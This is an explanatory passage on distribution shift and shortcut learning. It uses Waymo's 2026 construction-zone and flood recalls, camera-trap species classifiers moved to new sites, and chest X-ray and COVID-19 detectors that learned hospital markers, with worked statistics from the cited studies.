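Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sets different limits in different cities. By November 2026 it had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but only rides on city streets in places such as Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Its first moves abroad have been to Tokyo and London, where cars drive on the left. In 2025 it began collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers, working with a Japanese taxi firm, and announced its plans for London, according to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo to Launch Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in London in 2026* (2025).

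In London, too, Waymo began with human drivers. In January 2026 it had around 24 cars in the city, all driven by people who were mapping the streets and collecting data (Coast FM, *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'*, 2026). In April, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had started to drive themselves, with trained specialists behind the wheel. By then it had tested the cars on a closed course, and its local drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles, which its engineers used to train the software in a simulated London.

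In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, described to Koopman some of the differences between cities. Sirens sound slightly different in each city, and solid or flashing lights can mean different things. Waymo is also collecting data on where pub-goers prefer to be dropped off, which varies with the time of day. If a car cannot tell whether someone at an emergency scene is authorized to wave it through a red light, it can ask a remote operator.

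The London miles are better suited to teaching the car such everyday differences than to preparing it for rare events. If a situation arises once in every 100,000 miles on average and the drivers covered 50,000 miles, the chance that they never met it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Waymo's American cars, which by April were driving more than 4 million miles a week, would meet the same situation about 40 times a week. The company therefore has to rely on American experience for most rare events and on London for local rules. Neither is likely to cover events that are both rare and local, such as a British police officer directing traffic around a burst water main. Simulation can supply more of these events, but its accuracy is limited by what its designers can imagine.

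Waymo says its approach ensures the software "safely generalises to new environments". The crash figures in its announcement come from the United States, where it reports 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is evidence that the system works well there, but it would tell us about London only if whatever makes the cars safe in Phoenix also works on London's medieval street plan, among buses, cyclists and what The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) calls jaywalking pedestrians.

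Panigrahi also told Koopman that Waymo's models improve as the data become more diverse. If so, a car trained on many cities may drive better in Pittsburgh than one trained only there, which would weaken the case for restricting training data. Panigrahi gave no measurements, but the claim fits Waymo's practice of training on data from its whole fleet and restricting where the cars drive. By contrast, the developer of the English-only mail filter restricted the training data but could not control which messages arrived.

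Panigrahi said Waymo will start in London with a few cars in a smaller area than the one it is testing in, and expand from there. The company had hoped to open the service in late 2026, but by November it planned to open it the following year, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

### Construction zones on familiar freeways

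Waymo's most serious trouble in 2026 came on American freeways, where its cars started driving into roadworks. It had begun carrying passengers on California's freeways only five months earlier, in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Waymo described the events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and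 in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns all the cars and the fault was in software, the recall was done through a software update, without taking any car to a workshop.

Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might have driven between the cones to avoid something it treated as more dangerous. Training on more pictures of roadworks could help with the first fault, but it would do little for a car that detects the cones but gives too little priority to avoiding them.

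The report does not mention training data, and Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. Too few examples of roadworks in the training data would explain the recognition failures, but so would several other faults, and an outsider cannot tell which one caused them. In Phoenix, the domain was at least partly the cause, because the closures were planned and an up-to-date list of them could have kept the cars away whatever their models had learned.

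The remedy addressed all of these possibilities. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. The company began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to the freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that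 the incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo then issued a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had no final remedy at the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways.

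Eleven incidents in 40 days is a small number for such a large fleet. At 4 million miles a week, that is about one incident in every 2 million miles. But most of those miles had no closed lane in them, so we can't tell much from this rate about how reliably the cars handle one. A low crash rate over all miles is compatible with failing at about one in 900 closures, if the cars met 10,000 in that time, or at one in nine, if they met 100.

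### Cars that detected the flood and did not stop

During severe weather in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after the incident. Deep water on a fast road is surely rare in recordings of ordinary driving, so a lack of data may seem the obvious explanation.

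According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. This suggests that the car recognised the danger but responded wrongly. It may have learned that response from too few examples, but Waymo's description is equally consistent with a badly set rule.

Waymo first narrowed the domain in which its cars could drive, by tightening the limits on driving in bad weather and updating the cars' maps. NHTSA confirms that every affected car had this interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident. A full software remedy was still in development. The interim update did not entirely solve the problem. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, when its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

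A shortage of data seems even less likely to explain another case from November. On the day of its second closed-lane recall, Waymo also recalled its cars over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. In the collision behind this recall, the car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car could evidently recognize the gesture, but it seems to have stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. People who collect images of hand signals would be unlikely to notice this failure.

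Calling every failure in an unusual situation "bias in the training data" would therefore lead engineers to the wrong remedy about as often as the right one. Even a remedy aimed at the right condition can fail. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The regulator reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

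### Does a stated domain only move the problem?

A critic could say that defining an operational design domain only moves the problem, because the car must still recognise when it has left the domain. Waymo's cars were in cities the company had mapped and on freeways it had chosen, and conditions there changed overnight. Excluding construction zones from the domain, as the standard's example does, would not have stopped a car from entering one it failed to recognise.

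The size of the fleet makes this worse. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets an unexpected closure and the cars miss 2% of closures. They would then meet 50 closures a week and drive into one. If the company doubled its trips, it would have to halve the miss rate to keep the number of incidents the same.

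Showing that a remedy works is also slow. To be 95% confident that the cars miss fewer than 1% of closures, a company would need to see them correctly handle about 300 in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. The full fleet in this example would meet 300 closures in six weeks, but a company that has just taken its cars off the freeway cannot use it. A test fleet making 1,000 trips a week would need almost 58 years. The company would have to use staged closures on a test track or simulated ones, and then show that they resemble real closures closely enough.

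A company could also defend its domain by excluding each condition after the car fails in it. If it kept doing this, the domain would eventually become "wherever the car works", which gives a passenger or a regulator no information. Limits are more useful if somebody can check them without relying on the model whose weaknesses they are meant to cover. "No freeways" is easy to check this way. "No planned roadworks" can be checked if the road authority publishes its closures and the company updates its maps in time. Unexpected roadworks can't be ruled out this way, and neither can the moving line of patrol cars that Waymo's car tried to overtake.

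A domain is still useful, although the critic is right about conditions that only the car can detect. California could bar Waymo from freeways within a week of the November incidents and leave its service on city streets running, because the boundary between the two was clear. Nobody had to establish first whether the data or the priorities were at fault. The University of York's guidance similarly recommends considering further restrictions on a car's stated conditions if the developer cannot show that the car is safe enough in them.

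Retreating to a smaller domain has drawbacks, which is one reason companies widen their domains. Engadget notes that losing the freeways could change Waymo's routes, ride lengths and fares compared with an ordinary taxi app. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, and the regulator wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Even a long record of crash-free freeway miles would not provide that evidence unless it also counted the closures the cars encountered.

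## Wildlife cameras moved to new places

Outsiders could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove into roadworks because the training data had too few examples of them. Researchers who use wildlife cameras can answer that kind of question more easily, because they know where every image was taken and can retrain a model without the images from some places.

A camera trap is a fixed camera that heat or motion triggers. A study may use hundreds of them, which produce far more images than people can easily sort, so ecologists train models to identify the animals. They usually train a model on images from the cameras they already have, then use it on images from new cameras.

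### Why fixed cameras suit the question

Images from one camera all have nearly the same background. Suppose a camera overlooks a pool visited mostly by deer. A model can score well there by associating the pool with deer, without learning much about what deer look like. This shortcut fails when somebody uses the model at a similar pool visited mostly by wild boar.

Camera traps also avoid bias from photographers' choices. People prefer to photograph animals in good light and in the middle of the frame, so two collections may differ because different people took the photographs. A camera trap records whatever triggers it, so differences between images from two sites come from the sites or the equipment.

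### Twenty sites in the American Southwest

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used these properties to measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new site. They picked 20 camera sites at random from the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in 15 classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Staying within one region kept the species the same, so only the surroundings changed. They took the training images from ten sites and kept nine others for testing and one for deciding when to stop training.

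At the ten familiar sites, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days, so that seasonal changes wouldn't affect the comparison with the new sites. When they split the images at a single date instead, the familiar sites became harder too, because the vegetation and the mix of animals had changed between training and testing.

| Input to the model | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
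|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped images, counting a burst as correct if any image in it is | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Cropping removes most of the background, and it more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites. The gap between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new sites rose slightly relative to the error at familiar sites, from 2.2 times to 2.4 times. For an ecologist who corrects the mistakes by hand, the percentage-point gap matters more, because it determines how many more images need correcting at new sites.

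Cropping left a gap of 11 points, which is more than we would expect if the background were the only cause. A crop still includes a little background, as well as the lighting, the camera angle and the type of flash (some cameras used infrared and others a white flash). Any of these could explain the remaining gap. The mix of species probably does not, because Beery and colleagues found it similar across the two groups of sites.

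More images from the same ten sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. The model got 80.6% right when trained on a quarter of the cropped images and 83.4% when trained on all of them. The researchers estimated that the model would need 10,000 training images of a species to reach the error rate at new sites that it reached with 500 at familiar ones. That estimate is rough because the trend lines behind it fitted the individual species loosely.

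Finding animals transferred to new sites much better than naming their species. Detectors, which only draw a box around the animal, scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones on a standard measure of detection. Using only the most confident detection from each burst of images raised the score to about 85% at both. Many current systems therefore use one general detector everywhere and pass each cropped image to a separate model that names the species.

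### Harder sites or unfamiliar ones

A model may do worse at new sites because they are unfamiliar or because their images are harder to classify. The new sites may have more fog, or animals that pass further from the camera, so that even a model trained there would do badly. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain how to separate the two causes.

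Write A(F→N) for the accuracy of a model trained at familiar sites F and tested at new sites N. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

A(F→F) − A(F→N) = [A(F→F) − A(N→N)] + [A(N→N) − A(F→N)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the accuracy lost to the shift. Suppose a model scores 90% at familiar sites and 70% at new ones, while a model trained at the new sites scores 75% there. Of the 20-point gap, 15 points come from the new sites being harder and 5 from the shift. Better training could recover the 5 points, but recovering the other 15 might require better cameras.

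The correct control is therefore a model trained on data from the new sites and tested on the same images as the original model. A fair comparison requires as many training images as the original model had, and new sites rarely have that many. Koh and colleagues suggest a version that requires fewer new images, in which images from the new sites replace part of the original training set. This can understate the drop in performance caused by the shift, because the control model has to fit both groups of sites at once.

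The iWildCam2020-WILDS dataset has 203,029 wildlife images from 323 cameras in several countries. Researchers trained a model on images from 243 of the cameras, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and from 48 new cameras. Accuracy was 75.7% on the familiar cameras and 71.6% on the new ones, but the macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. An F1 score combines the share of a species' images that the model identifies with the share of its labels for that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. About a third of the images contain no animal, which helps keep accuracy high, and the larger fall in macro F1 suggests that performance dropped most on rare species.

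Koh and colleagues did not run the control for this dataset. They had assigned the cameras to the groups at random, so neither group should be harder on average, and they expected the gap in macro F1 to remain under a proper control. But the model's accuracy was only 62.7% on a second random group of 32 new cameras, which they used to choose the model's settings. Accuracy on the two groups of new cameras differed by 9 points, more than twice the 4-point drop from familiar to new cameras. That drop could easily be due to chance, though the 16-point drop in macro F1 is harder to explain by chance. The 2018 experiment calls for the same caution because its test images from new sites, over 23,000 in total, came from only nine sites.

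The researchers did run the control on a medical dataset in the same collection, where a model detects tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. The model scored 93.2% on tissue from the three hospitals that supplied its training data and 71.0% on nine slides from a new hospital. After the researchers moved a tenth slide from that hospital into the training set, the score on the same nine slides rose to 82.9%. About half of the 22-point drop must therefore have come from the shift, and adding more slides from the new hospital to the training set would probably have recovered more of it.

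### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Ecologists choosing between two models often have labelled images only from familiar sites, but want to know whether the model that is more accurate there will also be more accurate at a new site. Older theory is little help because it only limits how much a model's accuracy can differ between familiar and new sites, based on how different the two distributions are. Almost any pattern of accuracies is possible within that limit.

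In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For several kinds of shift, the points fell close to a straight line after they rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar data moved its point along the same line.

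They offer a simple theory of why this happens. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points with many dimensions. If the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that scores 90% on familiar data scores about 81.5% on new data, and one that scores 95% scores about 87.5%. The second model is more accurate in both places, so a manager can use the line to choose a model, but still has to expect accuracy to drop at a new location.

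The line is much less reliable for wildlife than for standard image collections. Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 on one standard collection. On iWildCam it was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, and only 0.54 for models trained on the camera-trap images alone. The two groups also followed different lines, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the training cameras do. In the theory, ImageNet would then correspond to extra data that carry information about the direction of the shift.

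*Accuracy on the Line* reports exceptions to this pattern. On the tumour dataset, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of artificial image noise and for a different division of the iWildCam images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) classes both iWildCam and the tumour data as cases where accuracy does not follow a line. This is consistent with the earlier R² of 0.54, because the paper counts a correlation as weak when R² is 0.75 or less. The paper also proposes a warning sign that needs no labels, based on how often two models give the same answer. This agreement follows a line only when accuracy does, and the line is then the same. An ecologist could check whether agreement follows a line on unlabelled images from a new site before trusting scores from familiar sites.

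Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data when wrong labels are combined with features irrelevant to the answer. Camera-trap archives have both. Some ecologists give every image in a burst the same label, so an empty frame may be labeled with an animal that has already left. Miller and colleagues still found that models that did better on familiar iWildCam data tended to do better on new data, so the dataset's wrong labels were evidently not enough to reverse the trend.

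### What larger and more varied data changed

By 2026, ecologists could download models trained on far more than ten sites. SpeciesNet was built from more than 65 million images, and BioCLIP 2 can name over 800,000 species without any training at the site where it is used. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 on 546 cameras from several continents. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. These scores count each species equally, and the researchers made the task easier by cropping the images and giving the model a list of the species at each camera.

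Larger datasets have therefore nearly solved the problem at some sites but left it serious at others. Users can't easily tell in advance which kind of site they have. Jeon and colleagues found that the model's average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to its accuracy there, so the safest check is still to label a sample of images by hand.

The choice of labels can distort such comparisons, as a British test shows. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) took DeepFaune, a European model built with images from more than 50 French partners, and trained it further on 42,719 cropped images covering 28 British classes. On 20,212 images from a volunteer project, the British version scored 88.8%, against 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet, an apparent advantage of about 30 points for local training.

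Much of that lead came from the labels. DeepFaune has a single label for squirrels, while the British version has separate ones for red and grey. When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's coarser labels, DeepFaune got 91.4% and the British version 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepFaune, the general model, could already recognise British animals about as well, but it could not make the distinction between squirrels that British conservationists need. Red squirrels are a protected native species and grey squirrels are invasive, so a feeder that gives contraceptives to the greys has to keep the reds out.

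Fergus also found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test images were already in his training archive, and he removed every burst that contained any of them. Archives get copied and merged, so training images can easily end up in a test meant to measure performance on new images.

New places remain a central difficulty in this research. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of night-time images from Japanese farmland and woods, lets researchers test changes of region, camera position, image type and lighting separately. In the setting that *WildIng* (2026) studies, the new region may have different species from the training region. A model that can only choose from its training labels will then mislabel any species missing from those labels, even if it handles the new background well.

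### A reserve that trains on its own cameras

A reserve whose cameras stay in place has a good reason to train only on their images. If camera 7 photographs mostly deer, the pool is useful evidence for the model. In the 2018 experiment, the error on cropped images was 8% at sites in the training data and 20% at other sites, so a reserve may gain a lot by including its own sites in the training data.

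Jeon and colleagues tested how well this works in practice. They divided each camera's images into periods of at least 30 days, retrained BioCLIP 2 on everything up to the end of one period, and tested it on the next. These are the averages for 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty:

| Training at the site | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past images | 53.2% |
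| Adjusted retraining on past images | 82.2% |
| Adjusted retraining on images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining made the model much worse, partly because a few species dominate most cameras. Across all 546 cameras, the two most common classes made up about 71% of a camera's images on average. Suppose an animal looks 20 times more like a lynx than a deer, but the camera has recorded 1,000 deer for every lynx. A model that has learned those frequencies will give odds of 50 to 1 in favour of deer. This keeps total errors low, but the reserve will miss nearly all of its lynx, which may be the animals it installed the cameras to find.

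The adjusted method has two parts. First, during training, it multiplies the weight of each species' score by the number of training images of that species, so the model does not have to learn that deer are common. It drops this factor when the model is in use. Second, it keeps the original model's parameters fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones, so a few hundred local images cannot overwrite what the model learned from millions. In a test on 20 cameras, each part alone gained less than one point, but the two together gained much more.

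Jeon and colleagues describe the adjusted method as consistently better than no site training, but it was worse at 5 of their 20 cameras. Site training added an average of 16 points at the eight cameras where the general model scored about 70% or less, and hardly changed the average at the other twelve. A reserve should therefore test a general model first and train its own only where the general one does badly.

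The last row of the table comes close to the control that Koh and colleagues recommend, because its training data cover the same sites and periods as the test. The general model scores 14.6 points below that row. Using past images from the site recovers 6.4 of those points, and the other 8.2 are mostly due to differences between the site's past and future images.

A reserve can do this with fairly little data and equipment. Fergus got similar accuracy on new images when he trained on a tenth of his cropped British images, about 150 per class, and one such training run took about 22 minutes on a single graphics processor. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that runs a general detector together with regional species models on the field organisation's own hardware, so images need not leave the site.

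### When the season changes or the camera moves

A camera's deployment distribution changes even if nobody touches the camera. Leaves fall, snow covers the ground, and some animals migrate. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in species by adding up how much each one's share of the images rises or falls from one period to the next. If deer drop from 70% to 40% and boar rise from 30% to 60%, the total is 0.6. The measure runs from 0, for no change, to 2, for a complete replacement of the species. One of their cameras averaged 0.12 and another 0.77. The measure does not capture changes in the background, which can happen at the same time.

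A model trained during one season may do worse than one with no local training. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, the general model scored 76.2%. After adjusted training on only the first quarter of the periods, it scored 73.1% on the rest. After adjusted training on three quarters of the periods, it scored 82.7%. These scores cover different stretches of time, so they may differ partly because some stretches were harder. Even so, a reserve that trains its model in summer cannot assume it will work in winter.

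Retraining every month is not always best either, because each round takes labelling time and some rounds make the model worse. Jeon and colleagues tried simple rules for deciding when to retrain, and none did much better than guessing. They also suggest that an older model may sometimes work better than the newest one in the coming period, since this December may look more like last December than like October. A reserve could keep its old models and compare them on a small labelled sample at the start of each season.

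Moving a camera is a more abrupt change. A model that relied on the pool at camera 7 loses that evidence as soon as a ranger turns the camera towards a path, even if the same deer walk past. It is safest to treat the moved camera as a new site. The reserve can record the date of the move, score later images separately and go back to the general model until it has labelled enough images from the new view. The detector will probably keep working, so staff can at least check cropped images of animals instead of sorting through thousands of empty frames.

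## Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital

Radiographers often place a metal marker on a chest X-ray to show which side is left or right. The style of marker varies between hospitals and has nothing to do with disease. But if the sick patients in a training set come mostly from one hospital, that hospital's marker predicts disease in that set, and a model can learn to use the marker as a shortcut instead of signs of the disease.

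Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia detector on 100 images from each of two hospitals. One hospital uses round markers and treats many pneumonia patients, while the other uses square markers and treats few. A third hospital, which supplied no training images, uses round markers in its outpatient clinic and square ones on its wards, where the sickest patients are.

| Marker | Training hospitals: pneumonia | Training hospitals: no pneumonia | Third hospital: pneumonia | Third hospital: no pneumonia |
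|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Square | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

A model that predicted pneumonia whenever the marker was round would be right on 160 of the 200 training images, or 80%. At the third hospital the correlation reverses, and the same rule would be right on 50 of 200 images, or 25%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ordinary training does not discourage this. The learning algorithm only reduces error, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that two features that reduce error equally well are equally good by that measure. A marker is probably also easier to learn than pneumonia, because it is bright and sharp and looks the same on every patient.

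### Three American hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested for this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained models on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and held out images from a hospital network in Indiana for external testing.

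At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images came from portable machines, which were used for people too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the labelling software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

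The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Trained on | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | NIH alone | Mount Sinai alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

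The model trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The combined set contains many pairs of images from different hospitals, and a model can rank those pairs by recognising which hospital each image came from. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using the X-rays themselves.

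The researchers trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal markers were a strong clue, but covering them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each image in a sample of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression could all leave traces that reveal the hospital.

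A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it would, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and deliberately varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
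|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on new images from the same two hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Scores there appeared to decline, but this could be chance, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the scores uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

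The same uncertainty applies to the original models. The one trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either model trained on a single hospital, so there is no sign that combining the data made it worse there. But a buyer who saw the score of 0.931 could have expected it to perform far better there than it did.

### Why held-out images miss the fault

Developers normally keep some images out of training and use them to test the finished model. Zech and colleagues did this for NIH and Mount Sinai, keeping all of a patient's images in the same group and stopping training when the score on a separate tuning set stopped improving. This testing detects a model that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the hospital, because the held-out images have the same markers and disease rates as the training images.

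In the notation used earlier, the training and held-out sets both come from p(x, y | S = 1), so any feature that predicts the answer in one also predicts it in the other. The round-marker rule would score about 80% on held-out images from its two training hospitals, even if the developer tested it on a million of them.

If both hospitals used the model and sent it images in the same proportions as in the test data, there would be no distribution shift, and the 0.931 would correctly predict its performance. That score would still be of little use to a doctor. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital she is in and needs to distinguish patients there who have the disease from those who don't, a task on which the model scores 0.805. Developers should therefore also calculate the score within each hospital, where a mark that appears on every image cannot raise it.

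This check can still miss shortcuts within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department on all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Training on data from one hospital removes the differences between hospitals, but it can leave differences between departments that a model can also use as shortcuts.

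### COVID-19 detectors built from two sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 from X-rays had few images of the disease, so many combined the ones they could find with older images of other patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated what models learn from such data.

DeGrave and colleagues first rebuilt a typical dataset. Its COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The images without COVID-19 were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. Almost any difference between the two sources therefore distinguished images with COVID-19 from those without. In a 2021 interview with the Allen School, his computer science department at the University of Washington, Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" and said it lets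 a system "just learn to recognize datasets". Scoring the model within each hospital would not have helped, because the NIH images included no COVID-19 cases.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, in which both kinds of image came from the region of Valencia in Spain. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts, but the results were similar. They report that each model had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the models lost roughly half of their apparent advantage over guessing.

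The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, had the same problem. Concept shift was also possible, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive while their lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

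Other datasets had similar problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the correct label in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that don't involve sharpness or contrast.

The models probably harmed few patients. At least one of them, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. The harm was mostly wasted research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason the first year of the pandemic produced so few clinically viable models. It adds that more data does not necessarily help, which makes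 sense if the extra images come from the same two sources.

Testing at an outside hospital is much better than testing on held-out images, but some shortcuts also work at the outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could score well at both partly by recognising men. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A model that has learned to detect drains may score well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has not yet had a drain fitted.

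### Scoring each pixel with a saliency map

To find out what their models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image according to its effect on the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. They used a more elaborate version called Expected Gradients:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

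Here x is the X-ray to explain, i is one of its pixels and f is the model's output. The method picks a reference image x′ at random from the patients without COVID-19 and blends it with x, using a random proportion α between 0 and 1. It measures the gradient of f with respect to pixel i at the blended image and multiplies it by the difference in brightness between x and x′ at that pixel. It repeats this with many references and proportions and averages the results to get the pixel's score.

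Suppose a simple model adds the haziness of the lungs to four times the brightness of the marker. In the reference images, the average haziness is 0.3 and the average marker brightness is 0. In one patient's image, the haziness is 0.8 and the marker brightness is 1. The lungs then score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the marker scores 4 × (1 − 0) = 4, so the marker dominates the map even though the lungs are far larger.

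The real maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers, the edges of the image, and arrows drawn on the images for publication. The edges probably mattered because the two sources positioned patients differently.

The researchers then checked the maps by swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the model's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, its estimated odds of the disease fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, so the model still gave the right answer. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than four had as large an effect as the marker. The experiment used only one pair of images, but it is stronger evidence than the maps because it shows how changing the marker affects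 the output.

### Generating the image that would flip the answer

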